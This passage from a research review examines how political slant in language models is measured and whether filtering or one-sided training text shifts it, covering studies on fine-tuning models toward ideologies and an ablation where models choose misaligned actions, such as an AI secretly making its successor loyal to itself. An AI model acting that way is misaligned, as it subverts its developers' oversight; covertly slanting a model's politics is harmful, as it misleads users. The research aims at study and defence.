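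Judges' agreement with people also varies. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings was 0.85 for 200 answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), it was 0.63 for 100 answers, which the researchers chose from the kind on which their judges disagreed most.

### Covert bias

A model can favour one side without stating an opinion. It might decline to say whether the minimum wage should rise, then write a forceful speech for a rise and a heavily qualified one against it. This model would look neutral on a questionnaire. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this covert political bias. It is hard to see in a single answer because each caveat may be reasonable on its own.

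One test for slant used 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model received the same request about both topics in a pair. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more qualified critique instead.

The researchers measured slant in two ways. Sentiment Consistency is based on how similarly a model frames the two topics, and Helpfulness Consistency is based on how directly it carries out each request. Either score can be misleading alone, because a model that hedges everything does well on sentiment and badly on helpfulness, while one that adopts whatever slant the user asks for does the opposite. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on Sentiment Consistency and 76.3% on Helpfulness Consistency.

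Neither measure shows which side a model favours, which researchers need to know when they study a filter. Helpfulness Consistency is an average over all answers, so a model can score 75% by helping both sides equally or by helping one side fully and the other only partly. A study of the minimum wage filter should therefore report the scores for each side separately.

Paired requests can also miss slant that appears only when a user wants advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions with no agreed answer. They first made each model choose a side, and treated that choice as the model's own position. In new conversations, they asked the model to argue for a given side, to help a user think through the question, or to advise a user facing the decision. They varied which side the user leaned toward.

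Two judge models scored every reply from −4 to 4, with positive numbers for the side the model had chosen. Let a be the score when the user leans towards that side and b the score when the user leans away from it. Then

own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

Suppose a model has chosen to support a higher minimum wage. If its replies score 3 for a user who agrees and 1 for a user who doesn't, its own influence is 2 and its ask influence is 1. It favours raising the minimum wage in both conversations, but less strongly with the user who opposes it.

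All six models showed almost no trace of their own position when asked to argue a side, so they would have appeared even-handed in a test of paired speeches. But when a user wanted help thinking through a question, the models one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 46% of replies if the model had chosen the opposite side, and in 16% if it had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view.

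The effect was weaker on public policy than on moral questions. Three models mostly followed the user's lean on policy, Grok 4.6 pushed its own position, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually gave no verdict. Yet when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. A study of their advice alone would have missed this difference. Pradhan and colleagues haven't compared their judges with human labels, and they used only one prompt template for each situation.

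### The probability of partisan text

Researchers can avoid asking questions altogether by measuring how well a model predicts text from each side. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. If a text t has L tokens and the model gives the whole text a probability P(t), then

perplexity = 2^(−log₂ P(t) / L)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. The measure also works for base models.

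Lerner and Yvon tested ten models and found that texts from social-democratic parties were usually easier to predict than those from nationalist parties. But left-wing texts were not always easier to predict. On speeches from the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the main centre-left group, 17.8 for the main centre-right group and 21.0 for the Greens.

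Length can distort the comparison, because later words are easier to predict when there is more text before them. Lerner and Yvon therefore matched the lengths of the party manifestos and speeches they collected from national politics. Perplexities also generally can't be compared between models that split text into tokens differently, but this wouldn't affect a comparison of the same model trained on filtered and unfiltered text.

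The larger difficulty is that a model can predict an argument well without endorsing it in its answers. Lerner and Yvon found that training a model to follow instructions barely changed which parties' texts it predicted best, while Faulborn and colleagues found that such training clearly moved questionnaire answers to the left. A model trained with few arguments against a higher minimum wage will probably predict those arguments less well. That would show that the filter changed the model, but not that users would get different answers.

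### When the filter also marks the test

The result can be circular if the same NLI model both filters the training text and scores the output, as in the headline experiments. Suppose the NLI model wrongly labels every balanced discussion of the minimum wage a contradiction, and so counts it as opposition to a rise. Before filtering, 100 of a language model's 1,000 answers oppose a rise and another 100 discuss both sides, so the NLI model counts 200 opposing answers. The filter then deletes balanced discussions from the training text. The language model trained on the filtered text still opposes a rise in 100 answers but discusses both sides in only 20. The NLI model now counts 120 opposing answers, a 40% fall, although the language model opposes a rise as often as before.

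Opposition that the filter misses causes a similar problem. If the argument about teenagers losing their first jobs passes the filter, the trained model may repeat it, and the scorer will miss it too.

A researcher could easily use the same kind of natural language inference model to filter training text and to score the trained model's slant, which would make the study circular. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, scored free-text answers with a BART model trained on MultiNLI. Their study was not circular, because they chose their training text by its source. But ul Islam and colleagues filtered chart summaries with the same kind of model, so a researcher who borrowed both methods would have the problem. In a sample that Feng and colleagues checked by hand, their scorer was right for 97% of the answers with a clear stance.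 That figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on balanced or indirect answers, and Faulborn and colleagues rejected the same kind of scorer for their own data.

### Controls for a filter study

A study of a viewpoint filter would need at least these controls:

- **A random-deletion baseline of equal size.** The deletions should come from the same subject. In the invented corpus, the low threshold drops 25,250 of the 100,000 passages that the keyword search finds. Deleting 25,250 passages at random from the full million would remove only about 2,500 of those 100,000, so the baseline model would see far more text about the minimum wage than the filtered one.
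- **Several paraphrases.** Every model should get the same set, with terms and premises from both sides and some proposals to lower the minimum wage. Some should avoid the wording of the target statement, in case the model has learned little more than that sentence.
- **Open answers.** These should include advice and paired requests as well as direct questions. The researchers should also count refusals and answers that avoid the subject.
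- **A separate scorer.** This should not be another NLI model trained on the same datasets as the filter. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), researchers used a judge from Anthropic, none of whose models they were testing, and then rescored the answers with a judge from another developer.
- **Human labels.** People should score a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the sample has to be large enough. Osman and colleagues found that their judge was right about 31 of 35 direct replies, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

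## Experiments that trained models on one-sided text

Several research groups have trained language models on text that favours one political side and then measured the models' political slant. These experiments test the third claim in the chain, that changing the corpus changes the model. They are weaker evidence about filtering, because the researchers trained finished models further on one-sided text instead of removing opposing text from the original training data.

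### News and Reddit posts from one side

In 2023 Feng and colleagues further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text, three from news outlets and three from Reddit. They sorted the news by each outlet's rating on the website AllSides, and the Reddit posts by forum. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful. The left-leaning Reddit collection had about 797,000 posts (35 million tokens) and the right-leaning one about 932,000 (47 million).

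The researchers gave each model the Political Compass Test before and after this training. The largest shift they report is on the social scale, where positive scores are conservative. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03, or 6 points on a 20-point scale. Most other shifts were small, though generally in the expected direction. Feng and colleagues took the small shifts as a sign that a model's existing lean is hard to change.

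Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score more than news did, by an average of 1.60 points compared with 0.64. News had more effect on its economic score, 0.90 points compared with 0.61. (Shifts in opposite directions probably cancel out in these averages, since the 6-point shift alone would otherwise bring the Reddit average to at least 2.)

RoBERTa doesn't write answers, so the researchers had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement". They compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". A large change in these probabilities doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the same posts would answer a question about wages.

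Feng and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa more extreme by training it for longer and on more partisan text. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed somewhat but never came close to the extremes of 10 or −10. More one-sided text therefore doesn't always produce more slant, at least in a model of this kind.

Choosing text by its source can also bring in opinions that the source's political label doesn't suggest. The researchers divided each collection at Donald Trump's first inauguration in January 2017 and trained separate models on the two parts. Most of the models trained on later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on earlier text. But RoBERTa was further left on economics when trained on later posts from right-leaning forums than on earlier ones, perhaps because users of those forums had become more hostile to big business and the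 political establishment. A filter with a target statement about one policy should be less prone to this problem, since it selects each passage by its content.

The slant also carried over to hate speech detection. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the RoBERTa models for this task, the one trained on left-leaning Reddit posts did better than the one trained on right-leaning posts at detecting hate speech against Black people (89.8% versus 88.0%) and worse at detecting hate speech against white people (85.1% versus 86.9%). These differences are small, but they remained after the models had trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples unrelated to the original posts.

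### Posts selected by a large model

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, came closest to testing a viewpoint filter. They used a large model to select social media posts that fitted an ideology, then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on those posts.

They took posts for the conservative models from Truth Social, which has a mostly conservative audience, and posts for the liberal models from Reddit forums associated with the Democrats. Llama 3 70B then rated every post from 0 to 3. The table shows what each rating meant for the conservative models and which NLI label comes closest to it.

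| Rating | Meaning | Closest NLI label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No political content | Neutral |
| 1 | Political, but left-leaning | Contradiction |
| 2 | Could express conservative ideology | Entailment |
| 3 | Strongly and explicitly conservative | Entailment |

A contradiction filter would drop only the posts rated 1. The paper doesn't give the cut-off, but Agiza and colleagues wanted to exclude posts without meaningful discussion as well as those that didn't fit the ideology, so they probably dropped posts rated 0 too. That would make their filter more like the stricter rule that keeps only entailed passages.

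The comparison with NLI labels is only approximate, because the large model scored each post against a brief description of a whole ideology instead of a single statement. It could give a 1 to a post about family shops struggling with their wage bills, even though the post contradicts no specific statement.

The filter left 9,000 conservative posts and 11,000 liberal ones. For each post, Llama 3 70B wrote an instruction that the post could answer, which turned the posts into question-and-answer examples. The researchers then used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains small additions to them. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the trained model uses

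W + sBA

where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one and s is a fixed scaling factor. Agiza and colleagues made the narrow side 16 numbers across. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, they had to train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One graphics card was enough for the whole job.

During training, the researchers tracked the change by asking the models a handful of direct questions, such as "Tell me what you think of Donald Trump and explain the reason". GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 (very left-leaning) to 20 (very right-leaning). The conservative version of Llama moved towards 20, and both sets of posts moved the models in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test. The paper presents these results as graphs and doesn't give the size of the shifts.

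Individual answers were less consistent. When asked about public education, the conservative version of Mistral called it "a joke" and the liberal version called it a fundamental right. But the liberal version answered "I'm a libertarian" when asked about its ideology. The models also picked up the style of the posts, and some answers were short, in lower case and poorly argued.

### Preference training on the same subjects

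Agiza and colleagues tried to fix the quality problem with a second kind of training data. Llama 3 70B wrote two answers to each instruction, one fitting the target ideology and one fitting the opposing side. The resulting data had 2,800 conservative examples and 2,300 liberal ones. The instruction in one conservative example is about how to make sure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer names the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected answer names *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and BBC News.

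They trained on these examples with direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training. Let g be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since the training began, and let b be the increase for the rejected answer. For each example, DPO tries to reduce

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − b))))

where β controls how strongly the training reacts to the difference. (The researchers used 0.1.) The loss falls if the preferred answer becomes more probable or if the rejected one becomes less probable.

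The DPO models also moved in the intended directions, and their answers were longer and better organised. But this is weak evidence about filtering, because DPO shows the model opposing answers and trains it to avoid them, which a filter can't do. The posts also mattered less here, since they only supplied subjects for Llama 3 70B to write about, and the slant came from prompts that specified which party to support.

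### Whether PoliTune isolates the filter

None of the comparisons in PoliTune isolates the effect of the filter. In one, Agiza and colleagues tested the format of the data by training a model on posts without turning them into answers to instructions, which shifted the model's slant less effectively. To measure the filter's effect, they would have needed to train another model on 9,000 randomly chosen Truth Social posts, each paired with an instruction as the filtered posts were.

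The missing comparison matters because the source was already one-sided. Suppose that 60% of Truth Social posts are conservative, 5% are liberal and 35% aren't political. A random sample of 9,000 posts would include about 5,400 conservative posts and 450 liberal ones. A perfect filter would select 9,000 conservative posts and no liberal ones, but a model trained on the random sample might shift nearly as far as one trained on the filtered posts. The filter would probably make more difference in a general web corpus, where the two sides are closer to balanced.

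### A thousand answers on one topic

Much less text can be enough if it consists of direct answers to political questions. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers at a time. GPT-4 had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions based on Pew Research Center surveys. The questions covered six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science.

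The researchers trained each model on one side's answers on one topic, then tested it on all six. Before training, they removed questions that also touched on any of the other five topics, so that a shift on those topics would have to come from something more general than the arguments the model had read.

GPT-4 labelled each test answer as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and a model's score was the average of these labels. A model that gave 70% left-leaning answers, 20% neutral and 10% right-leaning would score −0.6. The score can therefore shift by at most 2, from entirely left-leaning answers to entirely right-leaning ones or the reverse.

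Both models usually moved in the direction of their training data, even on topics they hadn't trained on. For example, training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made it lean strongly right on science. GPT-3.5's largest shifts were on the economy, where some came close to 2. It generally moved further than Llama 2, and Chen and colleagues found in a separate test that larger models were easier to shift.

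The researchers also varied the amount of text, training Llama 2 on answers about gender and testing it on three other topics. Training on just 100 left-leaning answers brought its scores on the economy and race close to −1, while 100 right-leaning answers moved both scores well to the right. On immigration, where the original model was close to neutral, 100 left-leaning answers moved the score to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning answers had almost no effect. Adding more right-leaning answers moved the immigration score to the right, but slowly.

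Mixing the political answers with other text didn't remove the effect. Chen and colleagues added 1,000 of them, about 2% of the total, to Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 general instructions and answers. Llama 2 still shifted substantially when trained on the mixture. Training on Alpaca alone moved it slightly to the left, so the researchers needed to compare the two results.

These scores probably overstate the lean that an ordinary user would notice. The researchers' prompt asks for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology" and tells the model to state its position clearly. The experiment therefore shows which side a model takes when told to take one, not whether it would express an opinion without being asked for one.

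GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the trained models, so a model might get a high score only by imitating GPT-4's partisan style. Chen and colleagues checked for this with the Political Compass Test, which has human-written questions, and with Claude 3 Sonnet as another judge. The models still shifted in the expected directions.

Slant that spreads from one topic to another could be a problem for a developer who only wants a model to favour a higher minimum wage. In American politics, opinions on wages, guns and immigration tend to go together, and a model may have learned this in pretraining. Training it on text that supports one opinion could then make it more likely to adopt the opinions that usually accompany it. A filter study should therefore also test the model on topics that the target statement doesn't mention.

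### Five positions instead of two

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tested whether training could also produce finer differences than a move from left to right. They fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B towards five positions in American politics: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. The first two positions, for example, might both include ending the use of fossil fuels, but one immediately and the other over a decade.

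Their main source was a website that collects politicians' policy statements. They placed each politician on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) based on whose bills the politician had co-sponsored in Congress, and divided the scale into five groups. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and added questions. The number of examples per group ranged from 2,093 for the centre to 6,843 for the progressive left. The models also trained on party manifestos with missing phrases, summaries of bills, and some of Chen and colleagues' data.

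One part of the training data came from an NLI model. The researchers wanted sets of five statements on the same subject, one from each position, in which distant positions disagreed and neighbouring ones didn't. They used a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI to get a contradiction score c for every pair in a set, then calculated

set score = the sum of w × c over all ten pairs

where w is −1 for neighbouring positions and otherwise equals the number of steps between them. A contradiction between the two ends of the spectrum adds up to 4 points, while one between neighbours takes away up to 1. A program started with a random set and kept swapping statements whenever this raised the score. It produced 2,362 sets, and each model learned to rank the statements by how well they fitted its own position.

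This is the only one of these studies in which an NLI model helped choose the training text, but the model didn't filter by viewpoint. Each statement's side was already known from the politicians' records, and every set included opposing statements. Contradiction scores rose with the distance between positions in the finished sets, but the program had chosen the sets to have that pattern. Paschalides and colleagues also didn't train a model without the ranking task, so the task's effect is unknown.

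Fine-tuning separated distant positions well. On the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, the average gap between progressive-left and centrist models was 7.38 points, compared with only 2.44 points when the researchers named the position in prompts to the original models. Also naming the position in prompts to the fine-tuned models added little.

Models trained on neighbouring positions scored close together. The gap was 1.03 points on the same scale between the progressive-left and left-wing models, and 1.88 between the right-wing and conservative-right models. Neither gap was statistically significant. A developer could probably use training data to make a model lean left or right, but may find it much harder to give it a precise position, such as supporting a $15 minimum wage and opposing a $20 one.

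The questionnaire results also didn't carry over fully to decisions about legislation, where the fine-tuned models that had looked strongly progressive were more moderate. In another test, each model decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and the researchers scored its choices on the same scale as the politicians'. Progressive-left politicians averaged 0.11. The original models scored between 0.11 and 0.15 when the prompt named that position. The fine-tuned models, without such a prompt, scored between 0.23 and 0.26, close to left-wing politicians at 0.25.

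### News scripted by a government

The other studies mostly used short posts or answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used whole news articles and continued pretraining, so its experiment is closer to filtering a large corpus. The paper studied Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts written by the government.

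They chose Llama 2 13B because it had seen very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents from one of three collections:

- **Scripted news.** These were newspaper articles that followed a government script.
- **Other state-controlled news.** The researchers matched these articles to the first group by topic, year and length.
- **General web text.** This was a random sample of Chinese pages of similar length from CulturaX, a public training corpus. It left out pages that shared long passages with state-coordinated news.

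The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, then fine-tuned each copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. They asked every copy 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama 2 model that had received only the English fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the extra documents had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each copy's answers about half the time.

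After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. A slightly less critical answer also counts as more favourable, so these answers did not necessarily praise the government.

All three collections made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. Some of the change must have come from training on Chinese text in general, and without the web sample, all of it would have been attributed to propaganda. Subject matter doesn't explain the whole difference either, because scripted news had a stronger effect than the matched news articles. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes. The model trained on other state-controlled news answered no and described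 a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

The effect also appeared in other languages, though all the questions were about China. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean. These languages share some written characters, and so some tokens, with simplified Chinese. Answers in English changed too. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with instructions in Chinese instead of English.

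The researchers also found that about 1.6% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX shared long passages with state-coordinated news. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies, which is one reason to filter by content instead of source.

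### How much text was enough

The amounts of text in these studies differ enormously, and so do the ways in which the researchers chose it.

| Study | Type of training | One-sided text | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Continued pretraining | About 800,000 to 930,000 Reddit posts, or a similar amount of news | By outlet or forum |
| Agiza and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 9,000 to 11,000 posts, or 2,300 to 2,800 preference examples | By source, then by a large model's ratings |
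| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 100 to 1,000 answers | GPT-4 wrote it to order |
| Paschalides and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Several thousand examples per position | By politicians' records in Congress |
| Waight and colleagues | Continued pretraining | 6,400 to 64,000 articles | By matching articles to government scripts |

The small numbers come from fine-tuning on answers to political questions, where the training closely resembles the test. A model trained on conservative answers to 100 questions can answer the next one in the same way. Ordinary articles and posts resemble the test less, and Agiza and colleagues' poor results with raw posts suggest that this difference matters. A filter for web text may therefore need to change far more than 100 passages to have a similar effect.

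Political answers made up only 2% of Chen and colleagues' training mixture and still shifted the model, so the opposing passages that a filter misses could also influence a model. In the invented corpus, those passages make up 0.65% of the remaining text at the low threshold and 1.5% at the high one. They would have less effect if supporting passages outnumbered them, but Chen and colleagues didn't test mixtures of both sides.

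Only Chen and colleagues clearly separated the topics they trained on from the topics they tested. The spread in Waight and colleagues' study was between languages, and the other three used training text that covered politics in general. (Other researchers have found broad changes after training on narrow datasets that contain no open political argument at all.)

Some evidence suggests that a slant can survive later training. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, it survived fine-tuning on English instructions, and Feng and colleagues still found differences between their models after training them to detect hate speech. But neither kind of training was meant to change a model's political slant. None of the five studies trained its slanted models on balanced political text, or put them through the lengthy training that companies use to make chatbots even-handed. Waight and colleagues also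 note that their model was trained on the scripted articles shortly before the test, and that recent text tends to influence a model more than text from early in its training.

None of these experiments trained a current frontier model either. The largest model of known size was Llama 2 13B, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models by asking them the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China more favourable than its English answers 75% of the time. This fits Waight and colleagues' explanation, but they couldn't change GPT-3.5's training data, so other differences between Chinese and English text could have contributed.

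### Adding one side or removing the other

All these experiments increased the amount of text on one side, whereas a contradiction filter reduces the amount on the other. Both methods can produce the same balance. Suppose the invented corpus of a million passages has 30,000 that support a higher minimum wage and 30,000 that oppose it. At the low threshold, the filter would leave 6,000 opposing passages and about 28,500 supporting ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. To reach that ratio without removing anything, the developer would have to add 112,500 supporting passages.

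The larger corpus would contain nearly five times as much support for a rise as the original and the same amount of opposition, while the filtered corpus would contain slightly less support and much less opposition. Adding passages can also teach a model new arguments and give it more training in making them, which filtering can't do. A large shift from adding text therefore doesn't imply a large shift from filtering.

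Chen and colleagues' mixture of 1,000 political answers and 52,000 general ones resembles what a nearly perfect filter would leave, with some text supporting a position, a lot of neutral text and very little opposing text. But they compared it with the general answers alone, which measures the effect of adding support. Measuring the effect of filtering would require a third mixture that also included 1,000 answers from the other side. This experiment would be simple to run because their dataset already has both answers to every question.

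## What leaving text out does: filtering ablations and corpus studies

Removing text from a training corpus can change how a model behaves, but in the closest experiment so far, adding favourable text did far more. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures what changes. They trained models from scratch with and without text about AI, using keywords instead of an NLI model to filter it. They tested how the models acted when told that they were AI systems, not the models' political slant.

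### Training without text about AI

Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on such text would behave that way once a prompt told it that it was an AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

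The filter was a blocklist. Some terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "LLM", were enough on their own to remove a document. Others, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a term such as "kills" or "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the later text. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats from the rest of the corpus, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. They accepted many false positives in order to miss as little as possible. For example, one flagged article praised AI for helping to diagnose cancer before warning against some other uses.

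The models were tested on 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned action (what the developers would want) and a misaligned one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

Some models also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced similar choices and acted well or badly. The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action in the 2,671 scenarios that resembled the synthetic documents. The ranges cover results from four opening instructions.

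| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34–41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28–33% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 9–14% |
| Filtered, with documents about well-behaved AI | 4% | 7–16% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 21–27% |

Filtering alone cut misaligned choices by 14 percentage points before post-training. Afterwards the reduction was 4 to 10 points, depending on the opening instruction, so about 30% to 70% of the effect remained. On the other 1,503 scenarios, which had no matching synthetic documents, the rate of misaligned choices before post-training fell from 40% to 22%.

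Filtering added much less once the corpus contained documents about well-behaved AI. It lowered the rate from 9% to 4% before post-training. After post-training, the filtered model did 2 to 3 points better under three of the opening instructions and 2 points worse under the fourth. When Tice and colleagues say the gap largely disappears, they mean this one, not the larger gap between filtering and doing nothing.

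In another version, the researchers did no filtering and instead added 500 million tokens of favourable documents to the last 1% of the base model's training. The rate of misaligned choices fell to 1% before post-training and was between 9% and 15% after it. Filtering had a smaller effect, even though it removed about 50 billion tokens, a hundred times as much text.

Surprisingly, the model in the last row of the table, which read extra documents about badly behaved AI throughout its training, ended up better after post-training than the one that read the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of a behaviour it has already seen described. But when they added the same kind of document only late in training, the model stayed worse than the unfiltered one, so the timing seems to matter.

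Part of the filter's apparent benefit could come from the format of the test. A model that always picks the first option scores 50%, because the researchers presented every scenario in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, which would have pulled its score towards 50%. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the 14-point difference this explains. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between identical runs.

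The post-training was simpler than what large companies use, and its safety examples mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests rather than the scenarios in the test. Post-training aimed at those scenarios might have removed more of the difference. Similarly, training a chatbot to be even-handed about politics could undo more of a viewpoint filter's effect than this experiment suggests.

### Why a topic filter is not a viewpoint filter

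The blocklist removed most discussion of AI, whether hostile, neutral or friendly. The equivalent for the minimum wage would be to delete nearly every passage that mentions it. A model trained on the remaining text would have seen few arguments for either side. A contradiction filter, by contrast, is meant to keep the supporting and neutral passages.

A contradiction filter might therefore work better than the blocklist did. The more relevant comparison may be between the two models trained on favourable documents, since the filtered one had read plenty of favourable text and very little of the opposite. Filtering made little difference there after post-training, but the favourable documents had already reduced misaligned choices to about 10%, which left little for the filter to improve. Those documents also covered the same situations as the test, whereas most web passages that support a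 higher minimum wage won't resemble users' questions.

Many of the favourable documents described an AI that considered the misaligned action and rejected it. Tice and colleagues think this may be why adding these documents worked better than filtering, which left the model with almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice. In a debate about wages, the closest equivalent is an essay that supports a wage rise and answers the case against it. A contradiction filter tends to delete such essays by mistake, so it may remove some of the most useful supporting text.

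The results may also depend on the topic, because the test prompts told the model that it was an AI and the deleted documents described how AIs behave. A model has no similar link to either side of the wage debate.

The design would still work well for testing a viewpoint filter. Such a test needs three models, one trained on the full corpus, one on a filtered version and one on a randomly reduced version. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from start to finish cost about $35,000, so three models of that size would cost about $105,000. Continued pretraining of an existing model would be much cheaper.

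### Removing knowledge

Filtering can be very effective at removing a capability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data and found that the effect grew with the size of the model. Their largest filtered models did about as well on medical text as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medical ability. This is some evidence for deleting single sentences rather than whole documents in a viewpoint filter too, despite the gaps this leaves in the text.

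Removing particular facts had less effect in *Under the Influence* (2026), which compared models trained on a full corpus with models trained without the text that supported certain facts. On one corpus, the full model learned only 52 facts that the filtered model did not, and on Wikipedia it learned 261. Even the full Wikipedia model answered only 13.4% of the test questions, so there were few facts for filtering to remove. Removing examples of a linguistic pattern had a much larger effect. For one easily learned pattern, though, filtering mattered only when the model trained on little text, perhaps because the filter missed some examples and a longer training run included enough of them to teach the pattern.

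An opinion is probably harder to remove than medical knowledge. A model that has never read about a drug can't work out the correct dose, but a model that has read about prices and demand could work out that employers might hire fewer people if wages rise, even if a filter deleted every passage making this argument. None of these experiments tested opinions, so this is only a guess about why the results might not carry over.

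### What open corpora contain

Most companies don't publish their training data, but some developers do, which lets researchers compare the text's political content with the answers of models trained on it. The latest version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* does this for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. A large language model labelled samples of the training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included non-political documents.

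On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The data for OLMo 3's later training had less political content, about 2.5%, but it was more one-sided, with a left-to-right ratio of 6.3 to one in the example conversations and 4.5 to one in the preference data. The researchers say that their classifier tends to mistake left-leaning documents for neutral ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also found a left-leaning imbalance.

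The invented corpus, in which 3% of passages oppose a higher minimum wage, probably makes the filter look better than it would on real text. Right-leaning documents on all subjects together make up only about 1.5% to 2% of the real corpora. Opposition to one wage policy must be far rarer, which makes it even more important to select passages by subject first.

The researchers also measured support and opposition on eight policy issues, such as the welfare state, migration, and law and order. The four pretraining corpora had very similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect linear match), although their makers had filtered and selected the text differently. Ordinary quality filtering therefore seems to leave the political direction of web text mostly unchanged, but it can change how strongly the text leans. On foreign policy and economic policy, the two less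 curated corpora differed significantly from the other two.

The models' stances also correlated with those in their training data. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 between the base model's stances and those in its second-stage pretraining text, and 0.96 between the fine-tuned model's stances and those in its fine-tuning examples. With only eight issues, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.59 to 0.98 and 0.80 to 0.99), so these results don't show that fine-tuning strengthened the relationship. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

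### Why these correlations don't show that removal would work

The slants of a corpus and a model can be highly correlated even if the data has only a small effect. Suppose three policies are supported by 80%, 50% and 20% of the documents that take a side on them, and a model supports them in 52%, 50% and 48% of its answers. The correlation is 1, but the model is nearly neutral on all three. If its answers kept following that pattern, raising a policy's support in the corpus from 20% to 80% would raise the model's support by only four percentage points.

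The similarity of the corpora creates another problem. Let M be a model's stances on the eight issues, A the stances in its own corpus and B those in a corpus it never saw. If r stands for correlation, then

r(M, B) ≥ r(M, A) × r(A, B) − √((1 − r(M, A)²)(1 − r(A, B)²))

With r(M, A) = 0.91 and r(A, B) = 0.96, r(M, B) must be at least about 0.76, so a model that matches its own corpus this well must also match the other one fairly closely. A high correlation with its own corpus is weak evidence that a model got its views from that corpus when a corpus it never trained on would also correlate highly with it.

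The study also compares issues with one another, whereas a filter changes the text on one issue. Support for the welfare state and for restrictions on migration may differ in both the corpus and the model for a shared reason, such as how the researchers worded each policy. To find out what removal does, someone has to change the balance of text on one issue, leave the rest alone and retrain the model. The researchers say their result doesn't show that altering the data would shift a model's behaviour proportionally.

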